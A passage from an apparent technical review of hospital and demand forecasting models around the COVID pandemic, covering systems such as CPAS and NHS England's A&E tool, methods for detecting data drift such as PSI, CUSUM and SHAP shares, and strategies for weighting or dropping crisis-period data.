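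*CPAS* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) describes a system that combined a forecast of hospital admissions with predictions for individual patients. The admissions forecast started from an epidemic model in which people move from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and then either enter hospital or recover. The model's rate of spread was based on Google's data on people's movements. A statistical model then corrected the result to fit each hospital's recent admissions.

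For each patient, CPAS estimated the chance of entering intensive care on each of the next 30 days. A simulation combined these estimates with a forecast of admissions. Suppose a hospital admitted 50 patients yesterday and 40 the day before, and the chance of moving to intensive care is 10% one day after admission and 4% two days after. Those patients will need 5 + 1.6 = 6.6 intensive care beds today, on average. For patients not yet admitted, the simulation drew characteristics from those of past patients.

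The table gives the average error in forecasts of daily COVID admissions across the hospitals in the data, over the following seven days.

| Date of forecast | CPAS | Epidemic model alone | Statistical model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2020, before the peak | 14.4 | 63.3 | 43.5 |
| 30 March 2020, at the peak | 46.5 | 324.6 | 120.6 |
| 23 April 2020, after the peak | 25.2 | 123.6 | 39.4 |

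Qian and colleagues also report results for the five hospitals with the most COVID patients. CPAS was the most accurate method at four of the five on each March date, but at only two in April. Its advantage at individual hospitals may have been shrinking as the first wave subsided, although 15 comparisons are too few to be sure.

The paper illustrates the system with a London hospital that needed a forecast on 23 March. CPAS predicted 35 more intensive care patients by mid-April, with a range of 20 to 50, and the hospital admitted 42. The example may be a reconstruction, because NHS Digital announced the first trials four weeks after 23 March.

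CPAS retrained all its models every day and checked them on held-out data each time. That would have helped with gradual changes in the patients, but several assumptions were built into the system's structure. The epidemic model left out vaccination and assumed that people who recovered could not catch the virus again. It also assumed that movement data could explain changes in the spread of the virus, which was more plausible during a lockdown than after one. Daily retraining could compensate for a while by adjusting the parameters, as Airbnb's refits did for its old cancellation assumption, but someone would have had to respecify the model to correct the assumptions themselves.

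### From the Early Warning System to a general A&E forecast

Faculty, a British AI company, built a second national system, the COVID-19 Early Warning System, with the health service. Computer Weekly's *NHS England deploys pilot AI tool to forecast A&E admissions* dates its delivery to July 2020. Faculty then worked with NHS England on the A&E forecasting tool, which differs from the earlier system in what it forecasts and the data it uses. Hospitals still use the A&E tool.

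| | Early Warning System | A&E forecasting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | COVID admissions and the beds they require | All admissions through A&E, by age, and since October 2024 also attendances |
| Horizon | Three weeks | One to three weeks |
| Main inputs | Positive tests, calls to NHS 111, Apple and Google movement data | Past admissions, weather, bank holidays |
| Reported users | Over 1,000 in March 2022 | 170 a month in December 2025 |

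Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* describes the older system's inputs, most of which depended on pandemic conditions. Free rapid tests ended in England a week after Faculty announced an award for the system in March 2022, and counts of positive tests became a much poorer guide to infections.

NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes the newer tool as drawing on lessons from the pandemic. The switch to forecasting emergency admissions mattered more than any technical improvement. Emergency admissions continue after a pandemic, and hospitals record them for their own purposes, so the new tool did not depend on a COVID surveillance system continuing to run.

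An early version of the tool still used a measure of COVID prevalence, which Faculty said improved its accuracy, and the company hoped to add weather data later. By August 2025, NHS England's list of data sources included weather but no measure of COVID. NHS England has owned and maintained the tool alone since Faculty's contract ended in April 2023.

The current tool takes much of its historical data from records of completed hospital stays and regular A&E reports. Neither is updated daily, so a live feed of emergency records supplies the latest figures. Another dataset tracks mergers between hospital trusts, which could otherwise look like a sudden jump in demand at one trust and a collapse at another. The assessment does not specify which years the training data covers or how the model treats admissions from 2020 and 2021. For a tool developed from April 2021 onwards, the full year of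 data just before development began would have been abnormal.

The accuracy display plots an old forecast against the admissions that followed, as in NHS England's example from 12 March 2024. A bed manager can see an obvious miss, but can't tell from one chart whether the forecast had a bad fortnight or is always slightly too high. To tell the difference, the manager would need to compare many dates or see an average error that shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

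The main published claim is that the tool is about twice as accurate as a baseline model. NHS England does not name the baseline, the error measure or the test dates, any of which could change the result. If the baseline repeated the previous year's admissions, for example, its errors would have been very large in spring 2021, a year after emergency attendances fell by more than half. A new model could have halved those errors and still been too inaccurate for planning beds. None of the official accounts cites an independent evaluation.

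Usage figures are also weak evidence of accuracy. The tool was available to 123 trusts in 2023 and to all trusts by the end of 2025, but the 50 organisations using it, which include regional health boards as well as hospitals, averaged only 3.4 active users a month. The Early Warning System seems to have had far more users. Faculty reported in March 2022 that 1,000 or more people consulted its forecasts daily. Use of the newer tool may grow for administrative reasons. Digital Health's *NHS hospitals using FDP AI tool to predict A&E demand* (2026) reports that all trusts must now join the data platform that hosts it.

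## Detecting that a regime has ended

To tell a lasting bias from a fortnight of poor forecasts, an organisation needs a statistic it can recalculate every day or week and a rule for when to act on it. Statistics based on a model's inputs are available sooner than forecast errors, which can't be calculated until the outcomes are known. But inputs can change without making the model worse, whereas errors measure its performance directly.

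### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A bank that lends to 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% should expect five defaults, but it may have to wait a year to count them. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, banks check whether new customers resemble those in the training data. Their usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI:

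PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a category's share of the reference data, normally the training data, and q is its share of the new data. Analysts first divide numerical inputs such as age into bands. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and above 0.25 means a change large enough to require action.

Suppose 70% of an emergency department's patients walked in during the training period and the rest came by ambulance. The walk-in share then falls to 50%.

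| Arrival | p | q | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked in | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Ambulance | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.511 | 0.102 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.17** |

This counts as a moderate change. Both shares moved by 20 percentage points, but the ambulance share contributes more to the PSI because it grew by two-thirds, while the walk-in share fell by less than a third. The L1 distance that Airbnb used would weight them equally. The PSI is infinite if a category was empty in the reference data but isn't now, so a hospital that adds "COVID-19" to its list of complaints will trigger an alarm when it records the first patient under it.

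The thresholds also ignore sample size. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out a correction. If nothing has changed, and there are n reference cases, m new cases and r categories, then

[nm / (n + m)] × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. With two categories, chance alone takes this value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For a hospital comparing 10,000 visits with another 10,000, that corresponds to a PSI of 0.0008, and a fall in the walk-in share from 70% to 68.7% would exceed it. Such a change is statistically real but too small to matter. With small samples the problem is the reverse. An input with ten bands and only 50 new cases will have an average PSI of about 0.18 by chance, even with a very large reference sample.

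In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted such false alarms by running several detectors for 30 days on daily batches drawn from an unchanged set of census records with 14 inputs. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

| Cases per day | PSI, alarm at 0.2 | Old-versus-new classifier, alarm at AUROC 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
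| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

To use the classifier, an analyst labels the training records "old" and the recent ones "new", trains a model to tell them apart and tests it on records not used in training. If the two periods look alike, the AUROC will be close to 0.5. The classifier can also use combinations of inputs, which a separate PSI for each input misses. For example, if older patients began to walk in and younger ones to come by ambulance, the overall share of each age group and each mode of arrival could stay the same. A flexible classifier would detect the change, but Singh's logistic regression would need an extra term for the combination. The method can also raise an alarm for a trivial reason, such as a software version number left among the inputs, which would separate the periods perfectly.

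Singh's classifier had few false alarms partly because it was insensitive. When he gradually raised people's ages, by up to 20 years, it flagged at most 46% of the affected days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single numerical input, reached 90% with almost no false alarms. That false-alarm count looks too low, because a test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on one input alone, and Singh counted at most 0.4. His alarm rule was probably stricter than the paper describes.

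Chance can also hide a real change. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one variable's average PSI was above the 0.25 threshold, but 27.5% of the simulated samples had a PSI below it.

### Input drift without harm

The PSI does not show whether a change in the inputs is harmful. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit score that treats more than two recent enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit, all customers gain an enquiry and appear riskier, although nothing about them has changed. That shift would make the score less accurate, whereas a change in the mix of customers might not. In Perth, the PSI for patients' main complaints was high for years while the admission model still worked well.

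A change in the inputs can also coincide with a loss of accuracy without causing it. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that predicts the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than five million American veterans. Of the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk at the end of 2016, 18.3% were hospitalised or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% at the end of 2020. Nineteen inputs, including office visits and hospital stays, had shifted markedly, mostly during the pandemic. But when the researchers rebuilt the score without the shifted inputs and the strongest predictors, it lost just as much accuracy.

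Their figures suggest a simpler cause. The share of all veterans who went to hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the score flagged about 48% of those who did in both years. As with the COVID risk score in Massachusetts, the drop in the outcome's frequency was enough to lower the share of flagged patients who had it. An alarm based on inputs would have gone off at roughly the right time but pointed analysts to the wrong cause. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which a similar mistake, confusing a change in inputs with a change in the frequency of the outcome, led to recalibration that made calibration worse.

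### Errors that keep the same sign

Once outcomes are known, an analyst can check whether a model keeps missing in the same direction. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up errors over time. If e_t is the actual value minus the forecast, it keeps one sum for forecasts that are too low and another for forecasts that are too high:

U_t = max(0, U_{t−1} + e_t − k)

D_t = max(0, D_{t−1} − e_t − k)

In CUSUM, the allowance k stops small errors from accumulating, and the method gives an alarm when either cumulative sum exceeds a limit h. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several projects that apply CUSUM to clinical AI.

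The tracking signal compares the smoothed error with the smoothed absolute error:

E_t = αe_t + (1 − α)E_{t−1}

M_t = α|e_t| + (1 − α)M_{t−1}

T_t = E_t / M_t

It lies between −1 and 1. It approaches one of those limits if every error has the same sign and stays near zero if positive and negative errors balance.

The table applies both methods to two invented series of weekly forecast errors, measured in numbers of patients. The errors have the same sizes in both series, but in the second they alternate in sign. The CUSUM uses k = 2 and h = 10, and the table shows the larger of its two sums. The tracking signal uses α = 0.2, starts with E = 0 and M = 4, and gives an alarm when it is above 0.7 or below −0.7.

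| Week | One-sided error | CUSUM | Tracking signal | Alternating error | CUSUM | Tracking signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | −3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.49 | 5 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.59 | −4 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 5 | **13** | **0.75** | −5 | 3 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 3 | **14** | **0.79** | 3 | 1 | 0.08 |
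| 8 | 4 | **16** | **0.83** | −4 | 2 | −0.14 |

Both methods raise an alarm in week 6 for the one-sided series and never come close to raising one for the alternating series, although the average absolute error is four patients in both series. A monthly MAPE report could easily fail to show this difference.

The tracking signal is a ratio, so a steady error of one patient a week would set it off just as a steady error of 40 would. With CUSUM, a hospital can set k so that a harmless bias never accumulates. Neither method detects errors that grow in both directions, so a hospital should also watch the average absolute error.

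Any such rule trades false alarms against delay. The table shows this trade-off for a CUSUM with k equal to half the standard deviation of the errors, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Alarm limit h, in standard deviations | Average gap between false alarms | Average delay, bias of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, bias of ½ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
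| 4 | 168 forecasts | 8 forecasts | 27 forecasts |
| 5 | 465 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 38 forecasts |

With daily forecasts, the lower limit produces a false alarm about every five and a half months and detects the smaller bias in about four weeks. But a national team watching 100 departments would get more than one false alarm every two days. With monthly forecasts, detecting the smaller bias would take over two years, by which time a 24-month training window would no longer include the crisis data anyway. Real errors also tend to come in runs, since one busy week often follows another, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table shows.

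All these delays start only when outcomes become available. An admission model's outcomes are usually known within a day. Outcomes for a COVID mortality score may take 28 days, and those for the veterans' score take 90. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* mentions predictions of death within six months.

Detection takes even longer when the outcome is rare. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of a hospital's 1,000 monthly patients will die, but the true risk has fallen to 4%. The model predicts 50 deaths a month and about 40 occur, but the monthly count typically varies by about seven through chance alone. The hospital would need around four months of data to be reasonably sure that the model was predicting too many deaths.

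### What feature contributions showed in Southampton

Duckworth and colleagues looked for a faster signal in how an admission model used its inputs. They trained an XGBoost model on the first 40,309 of 82,402 visits to Southampton General Hospital between April 2019 and April 2020. The pre-pandemic test used the next 37,367 visits, up to the national lockdown on 23 March 2020, and the pandemic test used the final 4,726. The AUROC fell from 0.856 in the pre-pandemic test to 0.826 in the pandemic test, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

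A hospital checking the model's performance each week would have detected its decline late. The weekly AUROC did not drop by a statistically significant amount in the first weeks of the pandemic, in March 2020, even though the patients and the department's procedures had clearly changed. Average precision, another common measure, depends on how many of the patients flagged for admission are really admitted. It rose during the pandemic because admission had become more common, even though the model had become worse at recognising patients who would go home.

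The researchers also tracked SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model's average prediction is a 30% chance of admission. For an 80-year-old woman who came by ambulance, it would predict 50% from the ambulance alone, 40% from her age alone, and 65% from both. The ambulance adds 20 percentage points to the average prediction and 25 to the prediction from age alone. Its SHAP value is the average of those two increases, 22.5. By the same calculation, her age gets 12.5, and the two SHAP values add up to the 35 points between 30% and 65%.

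When more patients need admission, SHAP values tend to grow for every input. To correct for this, the researchers divided each input's absolute SHAP value by the total for that visit, which would give the ambulance input 64% and age 36%. They then averaged these shares by week.

Three inputs became more important as the pandemic began: respiration rate, arrival mode and the "triage discriminator", a detailed code that nurses choose to describe the problem. The patient's main complaint became less important. The hospital's system had no code for COVID at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded specific symptoms, such as very low blood oxygen, in the discriminator. An analyst could have inferred from these shifts in importance that record-keeping had changed, which the AUROC would not have shown.

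The method is less convincing as an alarm. Respiration rate also became more important from December 2019, probably because of flu, while the model was working normally. A hospital that retrained whenever an input's importance jumped would have retrained unnecessarily. Duckworth and colleagues set no alarm threshold and counted no false alarms, since they were studying a break whose date they already knew.

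SHAP values come only from the model and its inputs, so they cannot show that patients with the same inputs now have different outcomes. Duckworth and colleagues therefore argue that if performance falls while the SHAP shares stay the same, the cause is concept drift. This test doesn't work when performance and SHAP shares change at the same time, as they may well have done in spring 2020. The researchers acknowledge that they could not formally detect concept drift.

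### Monitoring a mortality warning without outcomes

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues in Toronto looked for harmful data shifts without using patient outcomes. So few patients die on general medical wards that showing a mortality model has got worse can take many months, they point out in a 2023 preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*. The published version, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025), covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. Its model predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

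The detector runs data from old and new patients through the model and tests whether the two sets of predictions have the same distribution. It therefore focuses on input changes that affect the predictions. Comparing whole distributions also avoids a problem that du Pisanie and colleagues describe, in which the average prediction stays the same because one input raises predicted risk and another lowers it.

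Subasri and colleagues' detector found no shift when they compared all their pandemic patients with earlier ones. When they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months of patients had probably diluted the worst shift. The detector also found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model became less accurate for some groups of patients. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which measures heart damage.

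In the preprint, the detector found a shift for patients aged 45 to 64, but the model's AUROC did not fall, so an alarm does not always mean that the model has got worse. The detector can also miss a real decline. Concept drift, such as better treatment for patients with the same test results, can make the predictions less accurate without changing them, so the detector would find nothing.

The study's headline result deserves caution. Updating the model when the detector found a shift reportedly improved AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic over leaving it unchanged. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have averaged at most 0.56, little better than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the detector finding no overall shift in the same period.

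### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

Nurses detected one of the best-known failures, in a model that the University of Michigan's hospital used to warn staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

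In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts the sepsis model would have produced at Michigan and 23 other hospitals. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of each one's first COVID case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
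|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, alerts were up 43% while the number of patients was down 35%. The total number of alerts was slow to show the change. In the second week, the share of patients with an alert had already started to rise, but the total was slightly lower than before the pandemic because the hospitals had fewer patients.

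Wong and colleagues think that cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain the higher share. Cancellations alone cannot explain it, because even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the original 953 alerts would be only 14% of the remaining 6,634 patients. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, from COVID cases that the model flagged as sepsis, or from both. The study did not measure how many alerts were wrong, but the alerts could have been a problem even if they were all correct. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who worked on both papers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

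*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on data up to 2021 from two German hospitals. Neither AUROC nor the number of alerts changed notably during the pandemic, although calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The models were trained on each hospital's own records, which may have limited the changes. Some of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company.

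### Why an ending is harder to detect

The pandemic changed hospitals within weeks, but the recovery was often slow. Suppose a hospital built its model when 50% of patients walked in, and the share then rises by two percentage points a month to 70%. The PSI measured against the training data first exceeds 0.1 in the eighth month, while the PSI measured against the previous month never exceeds 0.002. A detector that keeps updating its reference data can therefore miss the whole recovery. The detector in the Toronto preprint updated its reference data daily using the latest 25,000 patients, or roughly the previous 15 months, so a slow change would gradually have become part of the reference data.

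Comparing new data with both the crisis and pre-crisis data may not show whether the crisis regime has ended. When the walk-in share reaches 62%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.06 against the crisis data and 0.03 against the pre-crisis data. By the rule of thumb, neither is a notable change, although the PSI between the two regimes is 0.17.

Detectors are also hard to evaluate without an agreed end date. Singh could measure detection delay because he introduced the drift himself on a known day. An alarm in January 2022 signalling the end of the pandemic would be two months early by Napoli and colleagues' definition and months late by one based on attendances in London.

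Routine refits can hide a persistent bias if the CUSUM restarts each time. In the table of weekly errors, the CUSUM reached 8 in week 4 and exceeded its limit of 10 in week 6. If the hospital had refitted its model and reset the sum to zero after week 4, but the bias had continued, the sum would have reached 8 again by week 8 without triggering an alarm. Resetting it every four weeks could hide the bias indefinitely. Analysts can avoid this by carrying the sum across refits and calculating it from the errors of the forecasts as issued, not those of the refitted model.

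Alarm limits may also have been set during the crisis. In Napoli and colleagues' study, limits based on errors from the pandemic would have been more than twice as wide as limits based on later errors. In Melbourne, where lockdowns made electricity demand easier to forecast, limits set during a lockdown would have been too narrow once buildings reopened.

People are also less likely to notice a regime's end than its start. Michigan's nurses complained because alerts had become a burden. When alerts become rarer, or a score overestimates the risk of death for patients who then recover, staff have less reason to report the problem. However, some changes at the end of a regime have known dates. Forecasters in England, for example, could have scheduled a check of their inputs for the week when free rapid tests ended.

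Most of these monitoring studies stopped too early to test whether monitoring can detect the end of a regime. The data from the 24 American hospitals and from Southampton end in April 2020, Toronto's end in August 2020, and those for the veterans' score and the German hospitals end in 2021. In a simulation of Northwell's self-monitoring survival model, an automatic rule responded as COVID became less deadly, but the simulation ended in April 2022. The Perth study ran through 2023, but its drift index was high almost throughout, so the index could not show when one regime replaced another.

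Airbnb's forecasters detected that a regime had ended when they found the outdated cancellation assumption. Katz's account has no dates, so how long they took to notice is unknown.

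## What to do with the crisis data

An analyst who concludes that a crisis has ended must still decide what to do with the data from it. Deleting the data may not work, because many volume forecasts need an unbroken history and there may be little newer data. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar describe six strategies for handling an interruption such as the pandemic. Each is based on a different assumption about what comes next, which affects both the forecast and its prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability.

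### Six strategies

| Strategy | What the analyst does | Assumption about the next regime | Effect on prediction intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model | Keeps all the data and lets the model adjust quickly | It will resemble the latest months | Wide, because the model discounts most of its history |
| Intervention variables | Adds variables that mark the crisis | It will resemble the time before the crisis | Too narrow if the crisis has lasting effects |
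| Set to missing | Blanks out the crisis months | It will resemble the time before the crisis, until new data show otherwise | Wide during the gap and until enough new data arrive |
| Estimate what might have been | Replaces the crisis months with estimates | The same | Too narrow, because the model treats the estimates as real data |
| Down-weight | Gives the crisis months less influence | It will be closer to the time before the crisis, but the crisis still holds some information | Depends on the weights |
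| Combine | Averages the forecasts of several strategies | No single assumption | Depends on how the analyst combines them |

Forecasters who use an adaptive model, such as exponential smoothing with a high α, don't have to decide when the crisis began or ended. But the model gives little weight to older data, so it loses the seasonal patterns from before the crisis, and once conditions settle it can follow random noise.

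The simplest intervention variable is a dummy that equals 1 during the crisis and 0 at other times. The model estimates the effect of the crisis separately, so it can still use data from every year to estimate how much busier Mondays are than other days. When the dummy returns to 0, the forecast jumps back to the pre-crisis level, which assumes that δ₃ = δ₁ in the notation for structural breaks. Setting the crisis months to missing starts from the same assumption, but new data can then correct it.

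Intervention variables can work well while a crisis lasts. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) forecasts demand in 24 European countries up to a year ahead. Its model normally assumes that recent shifts in the level of demand will persist, which helped less during the first lockdowns in many countries. Adding lockdown information made the forecasts more accurate during the pandemic, but a forecaster working a year ahead would have had to predict the lockdowns too.

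If one strategy forecasts a range of 60 to 80 patients and another forecasts 90 to 110, combining them by averaging the end points gives 75 to 95, which excludes both central forecasts, 70 and 100. Treating each strategy as equally likely to be right instead gives a range that covers most of both, and this range is wider when the two forecasts are further apart.

### Visitors to Australia and pedestrians in Melbourne

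Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar tried every strategy except down-weighting, which most forecasting software does not support. Their first example is the monthly number of short-term visitors to Australia. It fell to 2,250 in April 2020, after the borders closed, and stayed close to zero until late 2021. At the end of each year from 2019 to 2022, they forecast the following 12 months.

The adaptive models correctly predicted continued low numbers for 2021 but wrongly predicted them for 2022 as well. By the end of 2022 they had adjusted to the recovery, and exponential smoothing came closest to the actual numbers for 2023.

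The intervention model had two variables, a drop in level from March 2020 and a ramp, or steady rise, from October 2021. Its forecasts for 2021 were relatively good, but those for 2022 were particularly poor. At the end of 2021, the model had only three observations for estimating the ramp's slope, and its estimate was far too high. Because the model used logarithms, a straight ramp meant constant percentage growth. If arrivals had doubled in each of the three months, for example, extending the ramp to October 2022 would have multiplied them by another 1,024. Both variables ended in October 2022, which a forecaster could not have known at the end of 2021.

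Treating the data from March 2020 to October 2022 as missing left the model with only two recent observations for its 2023 forecasts, November and December 2022. Those two months pulled the forecasts down towards the actual numbers but were too few to show how much arrivals now varied. The prediction intervals were therefore too narrow, although this strategy should in principle give wide ones. Replacing the missing months with averages from the three years before the pandemic gave similar forecasts with even narrower intervals.

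The second example is the daily number of pedestrians at 25 sensors in Melbourne, which had six lockdowns lasting from 5 to 111 days. The researchers forecast one week at a time from 2020 until the end of 2021. An adaptive model forecast poorly for the first few weeks of the first lockdown, but only for the first day or two of later ones. A model with a lockdown dummy did slightly better, except around the first lockdown, when many people stayed at home before it began and were reluctant to return after it ended. The dummy switched on and off with the rules, but people changed their behaviour on different dates. The researchers had already treated the first lockdown as starting eight days early to allow for this.

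Averaging forecasts worked better when the strategies answered the same question. For pedestrians, the researchers averaged the adaptive and intervention models, which both predict what will happen, and the results were relatively good. For visitors, they also included the two strategies that estimate what would have happened without a pandemic. Those averages were particularly poor for 2021 and 2022, because they mixed answers to different questions and included the badly overestimated ramp.

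The researchers judged all these results from charts and gave no error figures. They argue that comparing accuracy makes little sense when some of the strategies aren't meant to predict the crisis months. That is reasonable for the crisis itself, but all the strategies are meant to predict the months after it, so their accuracy could be compared there. Only the visitor forecasts for January to May 2023 fall clearly after the crisis, which makes the study more useful for explaining the strategies' assumptions than for choosing the most accurate one.

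Based on those assumptions, they recommend intervention variables for a simple interruption, and an adaptive model for a complex interruption or when the next regime may be very different from the old one. Treating the crisis data as missing suits analysts who need forecasts only for the period after the crisis.

### When crisis data improve an estimate

Keeping crisis data can improve a forecast even when the crisis level was wrong for the new regime. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate its current level of daily visits. It has n monthly figures from the new regime and k from the crisis. Each figure varies around its regime's level with standard deviation σ, and the two levels differ by d. If the hospital averages only the new months, its estimate has no bias and a mean squared error of

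σ² / n

If it averages all the months, random variation matters less, but crisis months make up k / (n + k) of the average and pull it towards the old level. The mean squared error becomes

[k × d / (n + k)]² + σ² / (n + k)

Subtracting σ² / (n + k) from both expressions and rearranging shows that including the crisis months lowers the error when

d² < σ² × (1/n + 1/k)

The table gives the largest difference in levels at which 24 crisis months still help, if σ is 10 visits a day.

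| New months available (n) | Crisis data help if the levels differ by less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 visits |
| 4 | 5.4 visits |
| 12 | 3.5 visits |
| 24 | 2.9 visits |

The hypothetical department, which saw 70 patients a day during the crisis and 95 afterwards, should therefore drop the crisis months from its estimate as soon as it has one new month. A department whose level changed by 4 visits a day should keep the crisis months in its estimate for at least four months but drop them within a year. The formula assumes that monthly figures are independent, but in practice busy months tend to follow each other, so each new month adds less information and the crisis data stay useful for longer.

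A hospital doesn't know the true difference d and has to estimate it from the same few months. The standard error of that estimate is σ × √(1/n + 1/k), which is also the limit in the table. With four new months, a department whose true difference was 5.4 visits could easily observe a difference of zero or of 11. A significance test doesn't solve the problem, because it can miss differences large enough to matter. If the true difference were twice the limit, the hospital should clearly drop the crisis data, but a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time.

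The same trade-off between bias and random error applies to regression models. Pesaran and Timmermann showed in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (2007) that including data from before a break can be optimal. Analysts can also choose how much weight to give the older data. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* summarises later work by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, who found that when there is a single break, the best weights take one value before the break and another after it. When coefficients change often by small amounts, the best weights are close to those of exponential smoothing.

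For the hospital's estimate, the best total weight on the crisis months is

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/k + d²)

With four new months and a difference of 5.4 visits between the crisis and new levels, averaging all the data and dropping the crisis data both give a mean squared error of 25. Averaging all the data puts 86% of the weight on the crisis months. The best weight is 43%, which lowers the error to about 14 and counts each crisis month one-eighth as much as a new month. If the levels differ by 25 visits, the best weight is only 4%, and the error is only 4% lower than if the hospital dropped the crisis data. These gains assume that the hospital knows the difference between the levels, and they would be smaller if it had to estimate it.

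Software can choose how much past data to use by comparing estimates from windows of different lengths. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations on each side of a break. The average of all 500 observations differs from the average of the latest 250 by half the gap between the averages before and after the break. The method squares that difference and rejects the longer window if the result exceeds a threshold.

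*High-dimensional forecasting* adds that an analyst can use different data for different decisions. The full history may be best for choosing a model's variables even if a shorter window is better for estimating their coefficients. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tested automatic window selection on simulated data. When the data had no break, the errors were close to those from using the full history. With an abrupt or gradual change, the ratio of the selected-window error to the full-history error fell by at least 0.28.

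### Mixing periods in retail data

Shops face a similar choice with models of what customers buy. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) advises against training only on recent data. Many models need more data than that, and much customer behaviour did not change. For example, customers who buy hot dogs still tend to buy buns. Some pandemic habits, such as ordering groceries online, were also likely to last, while others, such as paying very high prices for hand sanitiser, were not.

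They suggest this procedure:

1. Divide the history into the time before the pandemic, the waves of panic buying and the steady period afterwards.
2. Draw a random sample from each of the earlier periods.
3. Add these samples to the data from the steady period and train the model.
4. Measure its performance and change the proportions until it is good enough.

Sampling is a rough way to down-weight old data. In the hospital example, keeping three of the 24 crisis months at random would give them the best share of the weight, 43%, with a mean squared error of about 20. Keeping all 24 at one-eighth weight gives them the same share but lowers the error to 14, because it uses all the data. Sampling is easier with standard software, though, and takes less computing when a shop has millions of records. It suits models that treat each purchase separately, but not time-series models, which need an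 unbroken sequence of observations.

An analyst who tries many mixtures on the same test data will eventually find one that looks good by chance, so the final choice needs a test on later data. Adulyasak and colleagues report no experiment comparing mixtures.

### Two hospital comparisons

A study from northern Thailand seems to show that dropping pandemic data can be a mistake. In *Time-series-based forecasting of accident-related referrals to Maharaj Nakorn Chiang Mai Hospital*, Srikummoon, Traisathit and colleagues (2026) forecast how many injured patients other hospitals would send to the Chiang Mai hospital each month in 2023 and 2024. They trained a seasonal time-series model on four stretches of data. Some left out the years before 2011, when the hospital fully introduced a system for auditing referrals.

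| Training data | Average error, patients a month | Share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2022 | 20.4 | 95.8% |
| 2011–2022 | 19.0 | 87.5% |
| 2007–2019 | 39.8 | 95.0% |
| 2011–2019 | 22.3 | 81.3% |

Leaving out the pandemic data almost doubled the error of the model that started in 2007. The researchers found this surprising and suggest that it may reflect the fall in accidents and referrals during lockdown and changes in referral policy.

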